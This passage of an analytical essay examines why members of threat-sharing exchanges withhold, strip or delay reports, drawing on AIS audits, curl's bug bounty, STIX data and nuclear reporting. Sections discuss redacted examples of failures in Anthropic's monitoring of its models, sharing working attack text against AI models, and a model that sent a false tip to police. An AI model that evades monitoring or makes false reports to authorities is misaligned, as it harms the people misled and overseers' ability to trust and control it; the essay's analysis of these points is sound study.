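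All of the user evidence comes from very small samples. The 2022 findings on quality rest mainly on eight interviews, although AIS had 304 participants in 2020. For the 2025 audit, DHS OIG contacted 135 participants and only 10 replied, none of them federal. People who answer an auditor are probably more engaged than the rest, and may have stronger feelings about the programme, whether good or bad. The complaints about context are more convincing than the praise, because they recur across several audits and CISA accepts them. CISA has written that practitioners still need speed but value context and precision "over volume and velocity alone".

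Official assessments can also be favorable when nobody has measured the value of what was shared. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that all seven agencies had developed the policies and guidelines the law requires. In 2022, DHS OIG found that a sample of indicators had been shared in a timely and adequate way, but the same report called the indicators inadequate for taking action. An agency can comply with a law on sharing, or a member with an exchange's rules, while sharing little that anyone can use.

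### Why the auditors did not blame the members

AIS has hundreds of readers, a handful of contributors and millions of indicators that few can use. The auditors attributed this mostly to causes other than free-riding, although it looks like a textbook case.

One reason indicators lacked context was the design of the system. The version of AIS that the 2022 audit examined had a limited number of fields for describing an indicator, and CISA had restricted some of the fields meant for context or made them optional. A member might have sent an address without an explanation because AIS had no field for one. CISA also removed background from some indicators that came from classified sources.

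Staffing was another factor. In 2017 and 2018, nobody at CISA worked on AIS full-time. The programme's manager spent half her time on it in the first year and a fifth in the second. In August 2021, funding ran out for two contractors who supported AIS, and CISA lost them.

Outreach was weak as well. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, according to The Record, and at least one major organisation didn't know the programme existed until it did its own research.

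The members were partly at fault. An agreement between agencies required federal agencies to mark their indicators with the original source and the date of last activity, but some did not. Some were also reluctant to share with international participants, though this may have been sensible caution.

None of this shows that strategic withholding was rare. The auditors were checking whether the government had done what the law required, and they couldn't know which findings a company had withheld. AIS also removes contributors' names before passing indicators on, so other members couldn't easily tell who wasn't contributing. Audits of this kind would probably have looked much the same if a third of the companies had been withholding findings on purpose.

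A better test would be whether members added context once they had somewhere to put it. In March 2022, CISA launched a new version of AIS with more fields for context. If members had been leaving context out only because they lacked the fields, the complaints should have faded. In 2025, CISA officials still reported that users struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their own sector, and that some avoided data without proper categories. That suggests the lack of fields was not the whole problem. But members also need staff to fill in the fields and security products that support the new format, and CISA said many vendors' products didn't support it. The remaining gaps may therefore still have little to do with free-riding.

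The audits do establish that the volume of reports is a very poor guide to their value and to how many members are contributing. AIS shared almost as many indicators in 2024 as in 2020 with about a third as many participants, and one member's increase alone would have raised the total nearly tenfold in a year.

### The programme and its law in late 2026

AIS operates under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about threats. The act first lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It then lapsed again until 3 February (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A further stopgap keeps its protections in place until 11 December 2026. Banks,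 utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

These lapses give honest members a reason to stop sharing. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes an executive at a security company who says some organisations paused sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse, until they knew the protections were back. He gives no numbers, but pausing is a plausible response to a sudden rise in legal exposure. An exchange that compared members' contributions before and after September 2025 could easily mistake such a pause for free-riding.

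The future of AIS is unsettled. CISA told DHS OIG in 2025 that it had no near-term plan to end the service and would finish evaluating its costs and benefits by 30 June 2026. It intended to fold AIS into a broader platform called Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. HigherGov's procurement forecast, *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform*, listed the contract at $50–100 million, with an award expected around April 2026. DiMolfetta's (2026) *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* reports that in October CISA set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities as it rebuilds after staffing cuts.

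### When plausible reports cost almost nothing to write

Software can produce millions of indicators, so sending a large number of them was never good evidence of effort. Written reports were better evidence because an expert needed a few hours to describe a flaw convincingly, whether or not it was real, but language models have removed most of that work.

The problem showed up early in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding software flaws. The curl project, which maintains a very widely used data transfer tool, had paid bounties since 2019. In January 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the share of submissions that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. He blamed a large number of poor reports, many of them written with AI, and the project stopped paying bounties at the end of January.

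AI may not be the only cause. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of the year's submissions were AI "slop". Removing them would have raised the share of real vulnerabilities only from about 5% to about 6%. Either people were also sending far more bad reports of their own or, more worryingly for an exchange, many AI-written reports were good enough that the curl team couldn't tell AI had written them.

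Reading the reports still took a lot of time. Stenberg wrote that each one occupied three or four people for between half an hour and a few hours each. At the minimum of an hour and a half of work per report, the team spends about 10 hours for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and about 30 when 5% are.

Low-value reports should be less of a problem in an exchange than in a bug bounty like curl's, because an exchange's members are known organisations that expect to deal with each other for years. Anyone could submit to curl, and a stranger with a small chance of a payment had little to lose by trying. But an exchange that requires a report each quarter, or ranks members by how many they send, creates a similar reward for sending something. When curl ended its payments, it removed the reward and accepted that it might lose some good reports too. An exchange could do the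 same by no longer counting how many reports each member sends.

Using AI to write reports can affect a member's incentives in two opposing ways. In the earlier example, a full report cost the AI developer 30 units, 8 of them for staff time, and a token report cost 2. The developer preferred the token report unless the chance of detection was above 28%. Suppose AI now does all the writing for both. The full report costs 22, because the legal exposure and the lost advantage remain, and the token report costs nothing. The threshold falls to 22%, so full reporting becomes slightly more attractive. But the chance of detection may fall by more than the threshold, because a token report no longer looks hurried or thin. A reviewer who used to spot an empty report from its vague wording now has to test its claims.

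AI can also produce good reports. In autumn 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of possible flaws, which led to dozens of fixes, and Stenberg praised the work. Models have improved a lot since then, so the share of AI-assisted reports worth reading has probably risen. The same tools could help the small agencies and companies that told auditors they couldn't put their findings in the format AIS requires. As that gets easier, a lack of staff will become a less convincing reason for not sharing them.

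## Reports with the useful detail removed

Software can help a short-staffed member write a full report, but the member's lawyers and managers still decide how much of it to send. Many sanitized reports are complete until these reviewers remove the details. The reviewers often have good reasons, so an exchange has to work out whether they removed more than those reasons required.

### How a report shrinks on its way out

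Imagine a bank that belongs to an exchange with 50 members. Its analyst drafts a report about an attack in which someone stole a session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in, from a named contractor. On 3 March the attacker used it to enter through the bank's remote-access product, the fictional Tollgate 4.2, and copied 40,000 customer records. The bank reset every password on 5 March, but the attacker stayed until the bank ended all open sessions on 9 March. The reset should have ended those sessions automatically, but an upgrade in January had switched that setting off. The analyst adds that other members can spot the attacker by looking for one session that appears in two countries within an hour.

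The lawyers delete the contractor's name because of privacy law, and the product's name because the supplier's contract has a confidentiality clause. They also delete the January upgrade and the failed password reset, which customers could cite in a lawsuit. The communications team takes out the number of records and the dates, in case a journalist gets hold of the report. The security team then removes the attack method and the detection advice, because an attacker could copy one and evade the other. The exchange receives this:

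> A member recently experienced unauthorised access through a remote-access tool. The member has contained the incident. Members should review their remote-access settings.

None of the reviewers did anything outrageous, but each weighed a risk to the bank against a benefit to other banks, and their job was to consider only the risk. Another bank needs to know both the product and the setting to check whether it is exposed, so removing either detail does nearly as much damage as removing both.

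Suppose that 10 of the other 49 members run Tollgate 4.2. With the full draft, each of the 10 could check the setting in an hour, for a total of 10 hours. The vague report may well be worse than no report. If all 49 members follow its advice and spend two working days each, they use 784 hours, and many of the 10 would probably still miss the problem because they have no reason to test what happens after a password reset.

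### What different kinds of removal cost

How much a deleted detail matters depends on what the recipient is trying to do. To reproduce the attack, they need the method and the exact product version. To detect it, they need the traces it leaves and rough dates, so that analysts know which logs to search. To fix the weakness, they need the root cause. They also need to know which fixes failed, which is easy to undervalue. A bank that doesn't know that resetting passwords failed elsewhere may reset its own and think it is safe.

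Generalisation replaces a detail with something broader, such as "a remote-access tool" instead of "Tollgate 4.2". It can be nearly as harmful as deletion, and it is harder to notice because the report still appears to cover the point. Mild generalisation does little harm, however, if the detail stays precise enough to use, as "early March" does for searching logs.

Aggregation combines several incidents into one statement, such as "members suffered 14 remote-access attacks this quarter." That might help a bank set its security budget, but the bank can't use it to reproduce, detect or fix any of the 14, or to tell whether they exploited the same flaw.

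Anonymisation removes the identities of people or organisations. It usually harms recipients the least, because they don't need the bank's name to change a setting. But they can't ask the bank questions unless the exchange passes messages on.

Removing a name doesn't guarantee anonymity. If 11 of the 50 members use Tollgate 4.2, naming the product narrows the possible senders to 11. If only 3 of those are in the north of the country, also mentioning the region narrows them to 3. Recipients need to know the product but not the region, so the bank should leave the region out. Some details are much more useful to recipients than others for the same loss of privacy.

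### Good reasons for leaving things out

Privacy law is the most familiar reason for removing detail. Countries differ on which details count as private and which a sender must anonymise, according to the research survey *Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (Wagner, Mahbub and colleagues, 2019). An international exchange may end up following the strictest rule. In the United States, federal procedures require agencies to remove personal information only when it isn't directly related to the threat. Under this rule, an agency would remove the contractor's name but could keep an attacker's email address.

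Governments classify information to protect their sources and operations. Wiley Rein's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* (2024), a law firm's summary of a joint report by US inspectors general, notes that many agencies have no way to move classified information into unclassified channels. Some also withhold information for fear of jeopardising current operations.

Antitrust law is a good reason to leave out prices, customers and product plans, but it seldom justifies leaving out a description of a technical flaw. Contracts can be a bigger obstacle, though a member can ask its supplier or customer for permission to share the details.

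Companies also fear that competitors will use shared information against them, as Wagner and colleagues report. This fear is often sincere, but an exchange between competitors can't accept it as a general excuse for withholding detail, because it would apply to almost everything worth sharing.

The best reason for removing a method from a report is that sharing it would spread a working attack. If each of 49 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. With five recipients, it is about 5%. Sending the full report to fewer members may therefore be better than sending everyone a report that nobody can use.

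### A test for excessive removal

For each missing detail, an exchange can ask whether including it would cause the harm the member cites and whether recipients could act without it. Removing a detail is excessive if recipients need it and including it would not cause that harm. If recipients can act without the detail, there is little point in arguing about the member's reason. The hard cases are details that are both harmful and necessary. For these, the member should look for a less drastic measure than deletion.

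| Detail in the bank's draft | Reason for removing it | Would including it cause that harm? | Could recipients act without it? | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's name | Privacy law | Yes | Yes | Delete |
| Number of records | Bad publicity | Possibly | Yes | Delete |
| Exact dates | Bad publicity | Possibly | Yes, given a rough date | Generalise |
| Product and version | Supplier's contract | Yes | No | Ask the supplier |
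| Upgrade that changed the setting | Lawsuits | Unlikely if the bank is anonymous | No | Keep |
| Failed password reset | Lawsuits | Unlikely if the bank is anonymous | No | Keep |
| Use of a stolen token | Helping attackers | Hardly, as the technique is well known | Only with difficulty | Keep |
| Detection advice | Helping attackers | Somewhat | No | Keep, for members only |

If the supplier agrees, the bank could send this instead:

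> Upgrading to Tollgate 4.2 can switch off the setting that ends open sessions after a password reset. In early March, an attacker with a stolen session token stayed in a member's network for days despite a reset. Ending all sessions removed the attacker. A possible sign of this attack is one session active in two countries within an hour.

This version protects the contractor and the customers, and largely protects the bank. The bank's lawyers could still object that an anonymous report may come up in court, and their objection would be stronger if the US law that shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing information lapsed again.

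A member that fails the test isn't necessarily free-riding, because the lawyers may never have heard from anyone who had to use a report like theirs. If they keep sending vague reports after recipients have explained what they need, an innocent explanation becomes less likely.

### How complete shared threat data are

The largest body of evidence on completeness comes from *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024). They collected about 6.4 million distinct records from ten public sources, dating from October 2014 to April 2023. The records all use STIX, a standard format for threat data with separate fields for details such as the attacker's method. More than 90% of the records were indicators.

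Recipients got very little beyond the indicators. In the older version of the format, only 3,482 of 3.8 million indicators (0.09%) included a ready-made rule for detecting the attack. In the newer version, senders filled in the standard's compulsory fields but often skipped the optional ones.

| Field in newer-format indicators | Compulsory? | Share that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern to look for | Yes | 100% |
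| Date from which it is valid | Yes | 100% |
| Written description | No | 93% |
| Stage of the attack | No | 17% |
| Who created the record | No | 10% |
| Expiry date | No | 1.4% |

When a field is empty, the information may still appear elsewhere. Of the newer-format indicators that described how an attack worked, 98% did so only in the written description, which people can read but security software can't easily use.

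Sanitizing probably doesn't explain most of these gaps. A detection rule normally contains no information about the victim, so privacy can't explain why it is missing. The sender may not have had one, may not have wanted to spend time writing it, or may sell such rules to customers. Jin and colleagues also found that sources recorded the same threat in different fields, probably because their web forms had different options and defaults. A shortage of fields also contributed to the missing context in Automated Indicator Sharing. Jin and colleagues' study left out closed and commercial exchanges, where members might share more because they know who is reading.

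The same data weakly suggest that anonymity reduces quality. At least one scanning engine on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security tools, flagged 99.8% of the web addresses with a named producer but only 77.7% of those without one. However, nearly all the addresses with a named producer came from PhishTank, which specializes in phishing. VirusTotal also uses PhishTank's listings, so some of the confirmation may be circular.

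### Sanitizing by published rules at the US Treasury

Removing detail can also be open and routine. A US Treasury office warns financial firms about cyber threats, using declassified material it receives from Treasury's intelligence office. It shared 118 notices and reports in 2023 and 2024, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026). The auditors reviewed all 118 and found no classified or personal information. Each had a Traffic Light Protocol label, and 110 had labels that barred recipients from sharing the material beyond their own organisation and its clients.

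Treasury's security operations centre, which shares much less, has a written procedure for redacting personal information and sensitive internal data. Its staff must also obfuscate malicious addresses so that nobody opens one by accident. The usual way to sanitize an address is to put brackets around a dot, which a recipient can undo in seconds.

Recipients of these products know that Treasury doesn't send them classified material, so they have no reason to be suspicious when a source is missing. The office also nominated people for 308 security clearances over the two years, and a clearance makes it possible to show someone the intelligence itself.

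Treasury OIG concluded that the sharing was adequate and timely, but its audit, like those of Automated Indicator Sharing, mainly checked compliance. Measuring what recipients lost would require comparing the declassified material with the originals. Treasury's own security operations centre complained of receiving "inaccurate, sloppy and/or unspecific reporting" from partners, which can overwhelm its staff.

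### Whether electric utilities hold back from their regulator

The electricity ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also enforces mandatory reliability standards on the same utilities. NERC keeps the ISAC's staff separate from its enforcement staff, but a utility has to trust that separation before it reports its own mistakes.

If utilities do hold back, they would likely omit some details and share others. They would likely share an attacker's internet address freely, because it reveals nothing about compliance. But the root cause might be that the utility failed to install an update months earlier, which could also breach the standards. A utility worried about this would leave out the root cause, along with any failed fixes that pointed to it.

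The evidence that this happens is indirect. According to Wiley Rein, the joint inspectors general's report found that fear of "regulatory consequences" had affected private companies' willingness to share, though this concerned sharing across the economy, especially cooperation with law enforcement. The experience of Treasury's sector office is more relevant. In earlier years, the office reported that private firms were reluctant to share because others might misuse sensitive information. In 2023 and 2024 it reported no such reluctance, and credited a memorandum on how federal members of a committee of financial regulators treat non-public information. This suggests that clear rules can reassure firms even when regulators are involved. But the office was describing its own success, and may not have heard from firms that stayed silent.

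Some utilities probably leave out details because of NERC's dual role, but this evidence doesn't show how many. A better test would compare how often members give root causes to the electricity ISAC and to an exchange that excludes regulators, such as FS-ISAC. Even then, utilities might share less because their lawyers are more cautious or because details of a power grid are more dangerous to share.

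### What a reader with the full version can find

The loss from removing details is easiest to see when somebody reads both versions of a report, as happened in 2026 with a public report rather than one shared in an exchange. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a redacted version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't share everything about its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

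METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded from examples redacted from the public version that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redactions, because examples of monitoring failures might show an attacker what the monitoring misses. But such examples are also embarrassing, so an outsider can't tell which motive led Anthropic to remove them.

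Generalisation can mislead in the same way. The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, points out that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording would be accurate for either 1.97 or 1.1, figures that would give a reader very different impressions. After reading the private version, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

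An exchange could use the same method. A trusted reader would read the sanitized report, write down what a recipient should do, then read the full version and see whether the advice changes. The sanitized report has to come first because it's hard to ignore the missing details after seeing them. Members of an exchange should usually pass this test more easily than Anthropic, since their reports go only to other members, while a public report can reach any attacker.

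### Making removals visible

The simplest remedy is to require certain fields. The STIX figures suggest that senders fill in what they must, and a 2022 US law on reporting incidents to CISA takes this approach. According to the law firm Wiley Rein, it requires companies to identify the functions of the affected systems, describe the unauthorised access and state its impact on operations. The firm, which advises regulated companies, worries about the burden. Compulsory fields can also attract filler, such as "under investigation" for a root cause that the member found weeks ago. An exchange should therefore let members answer "not known" when they don't have the information and "withheld" when they won't share it. A member who is hiding the answer then has to admit it or lie.

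A member that withholds something can also give a reason, and METR's reports offer a model. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report gave Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, and included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved four AI companies, stated that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said so. Such statements help readers judge how much to rely on what remains. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, and members of an exchange would have the same trouble.

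Members can easily invent reasons for removing detail, so somebody has to be able to check those reasons. A member could file the full report with a neutral party and send the others a sanitized version. METR has worked in a similar way since at least 2025, when Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). If a member reports an attack on AI models, the neutral party could also run the attack text against every developer's model and tell each developer whether the attack worked on its model. Only the developers whose models failed would need to see the text.

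This arrangement would be difficult to set up. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people have tried a private programme for sharing evidence between AI companies and found it very difficult. Cotra, who works at METR, favours publishing far more, partly because companies' public safety reports rarely contain enough detail for other developers to copy what works. That is a good argument for publishing safety methods, but a much weaker one for publishing a working attack.

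A neutral party would also hold everyone's most dangerous findings in one place, so a leak from it could do more harm than a leak from any one member. Members would have to trust its security, and the neutral party would need the right to tell the others when the removed details would change what they should do. Anthropic made no redactions to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it could have vetoed publication. An exchange shouldn't give its members a veto, because those with the most to hide would have the most reason to use it.

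## Reports that arrive after they have lost their value

A member can submit a complete report and still deprive the others of most of its value by submitting it late. The exchange can detect the delay only if it knows when the member found the danger.

### How a finding loses value

Most findings lose value gradually as attackers change their methods. Attackers move to new servers, rewrite their malware and drop tricks that no longer work, so last month's description fits less and less of what they are doing now. If a finding loses the same fraction of its remaining value every day, then:

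*value after t days = starting value × 2^(−t/h)*

Here *h* is the half-life, the number of days it takes for the value to halve. With a half-life of 10 days, a finding keeps 50% of its value after 10 days and 12.5% after 30. In the earlier example, the late report's value fell from 100 units to 10 over 45 days, which corresponds to a half-life of about 13.5 days.

A finding can also lose value suddenly, when somebody publishes it, when the recipients discover it themselves, or when the harm it warns of happens. It usually keeps some value even then. A company that doesn't follow security news may still need the report after the finding is published, and a bank that has suffered the attack can use the report to check whether the intruder is still in its systems.

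A member that delays a report risks the finding losing value or someone else publishing it first. Suppose a finding loses half its value every 10 days, and there is a 65% chance that someone else will publish it within 30 days, which would make the report worthless. A report sent on day 30 has a 35% chance of still being worth 12.5% of its original value, so its expected value is about 4% of the original.

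Different kinds of finding decay at very different speeds, so no single deadline suits them all. The half-lives in this table are invented.

| Finding | Half-life | Value left after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address of an attacker's server | 2 days | 71% | 9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Attack text that works on AI models | 10 days | 93% | 62% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
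| Root cause of an accident | 1 year | 99.8% | 99% | 94% | 84% |

Under a 30-day deadline, a member could send the address after it had become worthless. A one-day deadline would get the address to recipients while it was still useful, but members would also have to send root causes before they had worked them out, and recipients would gain almost nothing from getting those sooner.

*Generic Attribute Scoring for Information Decay in Threat Information Sharing Platform* (Alshehri, 2021) proposes a decaying score for indicators on MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data. An indicator starts with a score of up to 100, based partly on confidence in its source, and recipients discard it when the score reaches zero. Internet addresses and domain names need such a score because they change hands, so a recipient that blocks an old one may block an innocent customer. A malicious file's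 fingerprint hardly needs one, since the same file always has the same fingerprint.

Alshehri also points out that the formula above has the wrong shape for addresses. It makes value fall fastest at the start, whereas attackers tend to keep using an address for the first few hours and abandon it later. The formula may therefore overstate how much value a report loses after a very short delay.

The score measures whether an indicator is still correct, not whether it is valuable. A file's fingerprint can stay correct for ten years but be nearly worthless after a week, once the attackers have altered the file or every antivirus product recognises it.

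Lessons about what caused an event can stay useful for decades. The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), run jointly by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), collects reports of safety-related events at nuclear power plants. According to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), countries were still reporting events similar to those of earlier years. NEA (2019) wrote that almost all the recent significant events had happened before in some form, and that people usually knew the countermeasures. An old report could therefore still have prevented a new event. But prompt reporting alone wouldn't have been enough, because the information didn't always reach the people who needed it, and plants didn't always act on it rigorously.

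### Five times to record

To measure lateness, an exchange needs five timestamps for each finding. The example is again an AI developer finding an attack that also works on its rivals' models.

| Time | What happens | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Found | An engineer first sees the attack work | 0 |
| Confirmed | A colleague reproduces it | 3 |
| Fixed at the finder | The developer's own models resist it | 17 |
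| Shared | The developer sends the full report to the exchange | 24 |
| Public | An outside researcher publishes the same attack | 40 |

Two measures follow from these:

*holding time = time shared − time confirmed*

*lead time = time when the recipient would otherwise have known − time shared*

The developer's holding time is 21 days. Its report gives 16 days of lead time to a rival that would otherwise have learned of the attack from the researcher, and 6 days to a rival whose own team would have found it on day 30. A rival that found the attack on day 20 gets no lead time.

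A short holding time doesn't guarantee a long lead time. A member can share a finding within an hour and learn that everybody already knew it, or hold one for months and still be far ahead of the others. An exchange should therefore judge a member's conduct by holding time, and the value of the report mainly by lead time.

Lead time is also much harder to measure. Once recipients have read a report, nobody can observe when they would have found the danger without it. For recipients that follow the news, the date the danger became public gives a rough upper limit on when they would have found it, provided the report didn't affect that date.

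The date of the fix divides the holding time into two parts. Suppose a finding is worth 100 units to rivals when the developer confirms it on day 3, and its value has a half-life of 10 days. It is worth about 38 units when the developer finishes its fix on day 17 and about 23 when it shares the finding on day 24. The developer can say that it was protecting its own users during the first 14 days, when the finding lost about 62 units of value. That explanation does not cover the last 7 days, when the finding lost about 15 more.

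### Choosing when a finding counts as confirmed

Suppose the exchange requires members to share findings within seven days of confirming them. The developer missed that deadline by two weeks, but it could have appeared to comply, without lying, by confirming the attack later. It might have asked for another round of tests, or left the finding marked "under investigation" until a committee approved it. If the committee met on day 20, the recorded holding time would be 4 days.

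Counting the deadline from when the member finds the danger would close this loophole, but it would push members to report every suspicion. A better rule might be to treat a finding as confirmed no later than when the member first acts on it, because companies rarely write a fix, pay a bounty or warn a customer over a danger they don't believe in. If the developer's engineers started on the fix on day 4, the code history would show it, and the deadline would run from that day instead of the committee's later date.

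Nuclear regulators can make a similar check. Under IAEA guidance, a plant's preliminary report to its regulator should state when the event happened and when it was detected. The guidance also advises regulators to check whether reports arrived on time.

Records make dates harder to manipulate, but members can still do it because they keep the records themselves. An engineer can discuss a finding by phone instead of writing it down, or open the official record two weeks late. A strict rule might even discourage people from writing down their suspicions, making the company less safe. The exchange could reduce the problem by adding a second, looser deadline that runs from discovery, such as 14 days to send a short notice whether or not the member has confirmed anything. This could help because an engineer who has just seen an attack work has little reason yet to hide the date.

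A member's pattern of delays may be more informative than any single delay. A member that is short of staff should be slow to report most of its findings. If it reports quickly when it needs help but slowly when the danger is mainly to its rivals, a staff shortage is a less convincing explanation.

### How late threat feeds are

The best measurements of delay come from threat feeds, which are continually updated lists of indicators. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, followed 17 open feeds for 14 months and 7 more for 7 months. Most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. A finding with a half-life of 10 days would have lost three quarters of its value after 20 days.

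The real loss could be smaller, because an address that attackers are still using after 20 days will probably stay in use longer than most, so listing it may still be useful. It could also be larger, because attackers may have abandoned many other addresses before any feed listed them, leaving recipients with no warning about those.

The 20 days include the time before anybody noticed the activity, so they don't measure how long a report was held back. An attacker's server might run undetected for 19 days and appear on a feed the next day, or somebody might spot it on day 1 and wait 19 days to list it. Any delay counted from the incident itself has this ambiguity, including the two months Anthropic took to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent to Philadelphia police.

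Paying for intelligence doesn't guarantee speed either. Two leading commercial vendors both claim to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet their indicators for these groups overlap by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When an indicator does appear in both feeds, one vendor's customers receive it about a month after the other's, on average. The great majority of indicators appear in only one feed. Some of these may have been valuable discoveries, and others may have been wrong or too minor for the other vendor to list.

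Software could make comparisons like these routine. *FeedMeter*, a more recent project, automatically monitors feeds using eight metrics that approximate their quality. Its developers tested a prototype on more than 150 open sources over four years. An exchange could use similar software to check whether each member usually shares indicators before or after they appear elsewhere.

The results for feeds don't transfer directly to exchanges. The operator of an open feed usually hasn't promised anyone prompt listings, so a late listing isn't free-riding. Members of a closed exchange might be faster because they have made commitments to each other, or slower because more people have to approve what they send.

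### How late nuclear event reports are

The nuclear industry's systems are closer to a safety exchange because their participants have agreed to report to each other. Participation in the IRS is voluntary. Each of the 35 countries appoints a national coordinator, who decides which events are of international interest. Together, the countries send about 80 reports a year, or just over two each.

The timeliness targets are loose. Under the rules in force before IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022), a country could send a short preliminary report within one month of an event if the information was time-sensitive. That month ran from the date of the event, which a country can't easily change. The IAEA (2024) guidelines for FINAS, a sister system covering facilities such as uranium enrichment and fuel fabrication plants, don't set a deadline in days. Countries should submit a report "as soon as all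 the required information is available", and a preliminary report on an important event "as soon as practicable". A country that wants to delay a report can easily decide that it needs more information.

NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015) lists timeliness among the weaknesses of international reporting and attributes some of the delays to translation and a lack of resources. It recommends that senior regulators make sure reports arrive on time. The assessment is weak evidence about current practice because it dates from 2006 and NEA reprinted it largely unchanged. A general complaint about timeliness also does not establish whether a typical report was two weeks or two years late.

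The exchange can add to the delay. IAEA staff generally review a FINAS report within 30 days of receiving it and may send the country comments. If the country doesn't reply within another 30 days, the IAEA publishes the original version. Recipients may therefore wait about two months after the country submits its report. In that time, a report on a root cause with a half-life of one year loses about 11% of its value. A report on an attack with a half-life of 10 days would lose 98%, so an exchange among AI developers couldn't copy this procedure.

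Nuclear operators also have their own exchange, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes how peer reviewers check whether plants have carried out the recommendations in WANO's most important reports. Reviewers with that access could also measure holding time directly, which outsiders can't do, by comparing the date of an event in a plant's log with the date the plant reported it.

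Aviation has a similar problem with late reports. Flight Safety Foundation's *Failure to Report* (2023) cites a finding by the International Air Transport Association, the airline trade group, that more than half of the world's accident investigation reports in the previous five years had failed to meet international standards for "timely and thorough" reporting. The figure covers both late reports and thin ones, so the share that were late could be much lower.

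Accident investigators are mostly public bodies, and regulators in different countries don't compete for customers. Both may have other reasons to delay, such as embarrassment, but they have much less to gain than a company does from keeping a rival uninformed. If their reports are also often late, a late report from a company is only weak evidence of free-riding.

### When waiting is justified

One good argument members have for delay is that checking a finding prevents false alarms. Griffioen and colleagues found that blocking the addresses on threat feeds could cut off many innocent users.

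How long a member can reasonably spend checking a finding before sharing it depends on how quickly the finding loses value. Suppose a new finding has a 60% chance of being real. If real, it is worth 100 units at first, with a half-life of 10 days. If false, it does recipients 50 units of harm. Sharing it at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 units. A three-day check that catches every false alarm raises this to 0.6 × 81, or about 49, so the member should check first. But if the check takes 30 days, the expected value falls to 7.5.

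In this example, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about six days. With a half-life of two days, the limit would be a little over one day. A member could also share the finding early and mark it as unconfirmed. Recipients would then be less likely to overreact, so waiting would be harder to justify.

The other argument is that a member should protect its own users before it tells anyone else. If the AI developer shares the attack while its models are still vulnerable, a recipient may leak it and the developer's users will suffer, but a leak after the fix can't hurt them.

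This argument is stronger in large exchanges than in small ones. In the example, the 14-day wait for the fix caused rivals to lose 62 units. Suppose that a leak during those days would do 500 units of damage to the developer's users, and that each recipient again has a 1% chance of leaking. The expected damage is about 20 units with 4 recipients, so the developer should share immediately. It rises to about 195 units with 49 recipients, and the developer should then wait or tell only a few of them.

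Letting members fix a flaw before they report it can delay the report indefinitely. Some flaws take a year to repair, and developers may never find a complete fix for some attacks on AI models. Under this rule, a member that wants to withhold a finding could simply take longer over the fix.

### Why coordinated disclosure is different

In software security, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure limits this kind of delay. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, gives it time to write a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days under its 2025 policy, or 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker finishes in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix.

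Coordinated disclosure is mostly an argument against holding back a finding from other members, though a member could cite it as a defence. The researcher tells the maker immediately and the public later, because the maker has to write the fix. In an exchange among AI developers, each rival has to fix its own models, so the rivals are in the same position as the maker. A developer that doesn't tell them about the attack is withholding it from the people who need to act.

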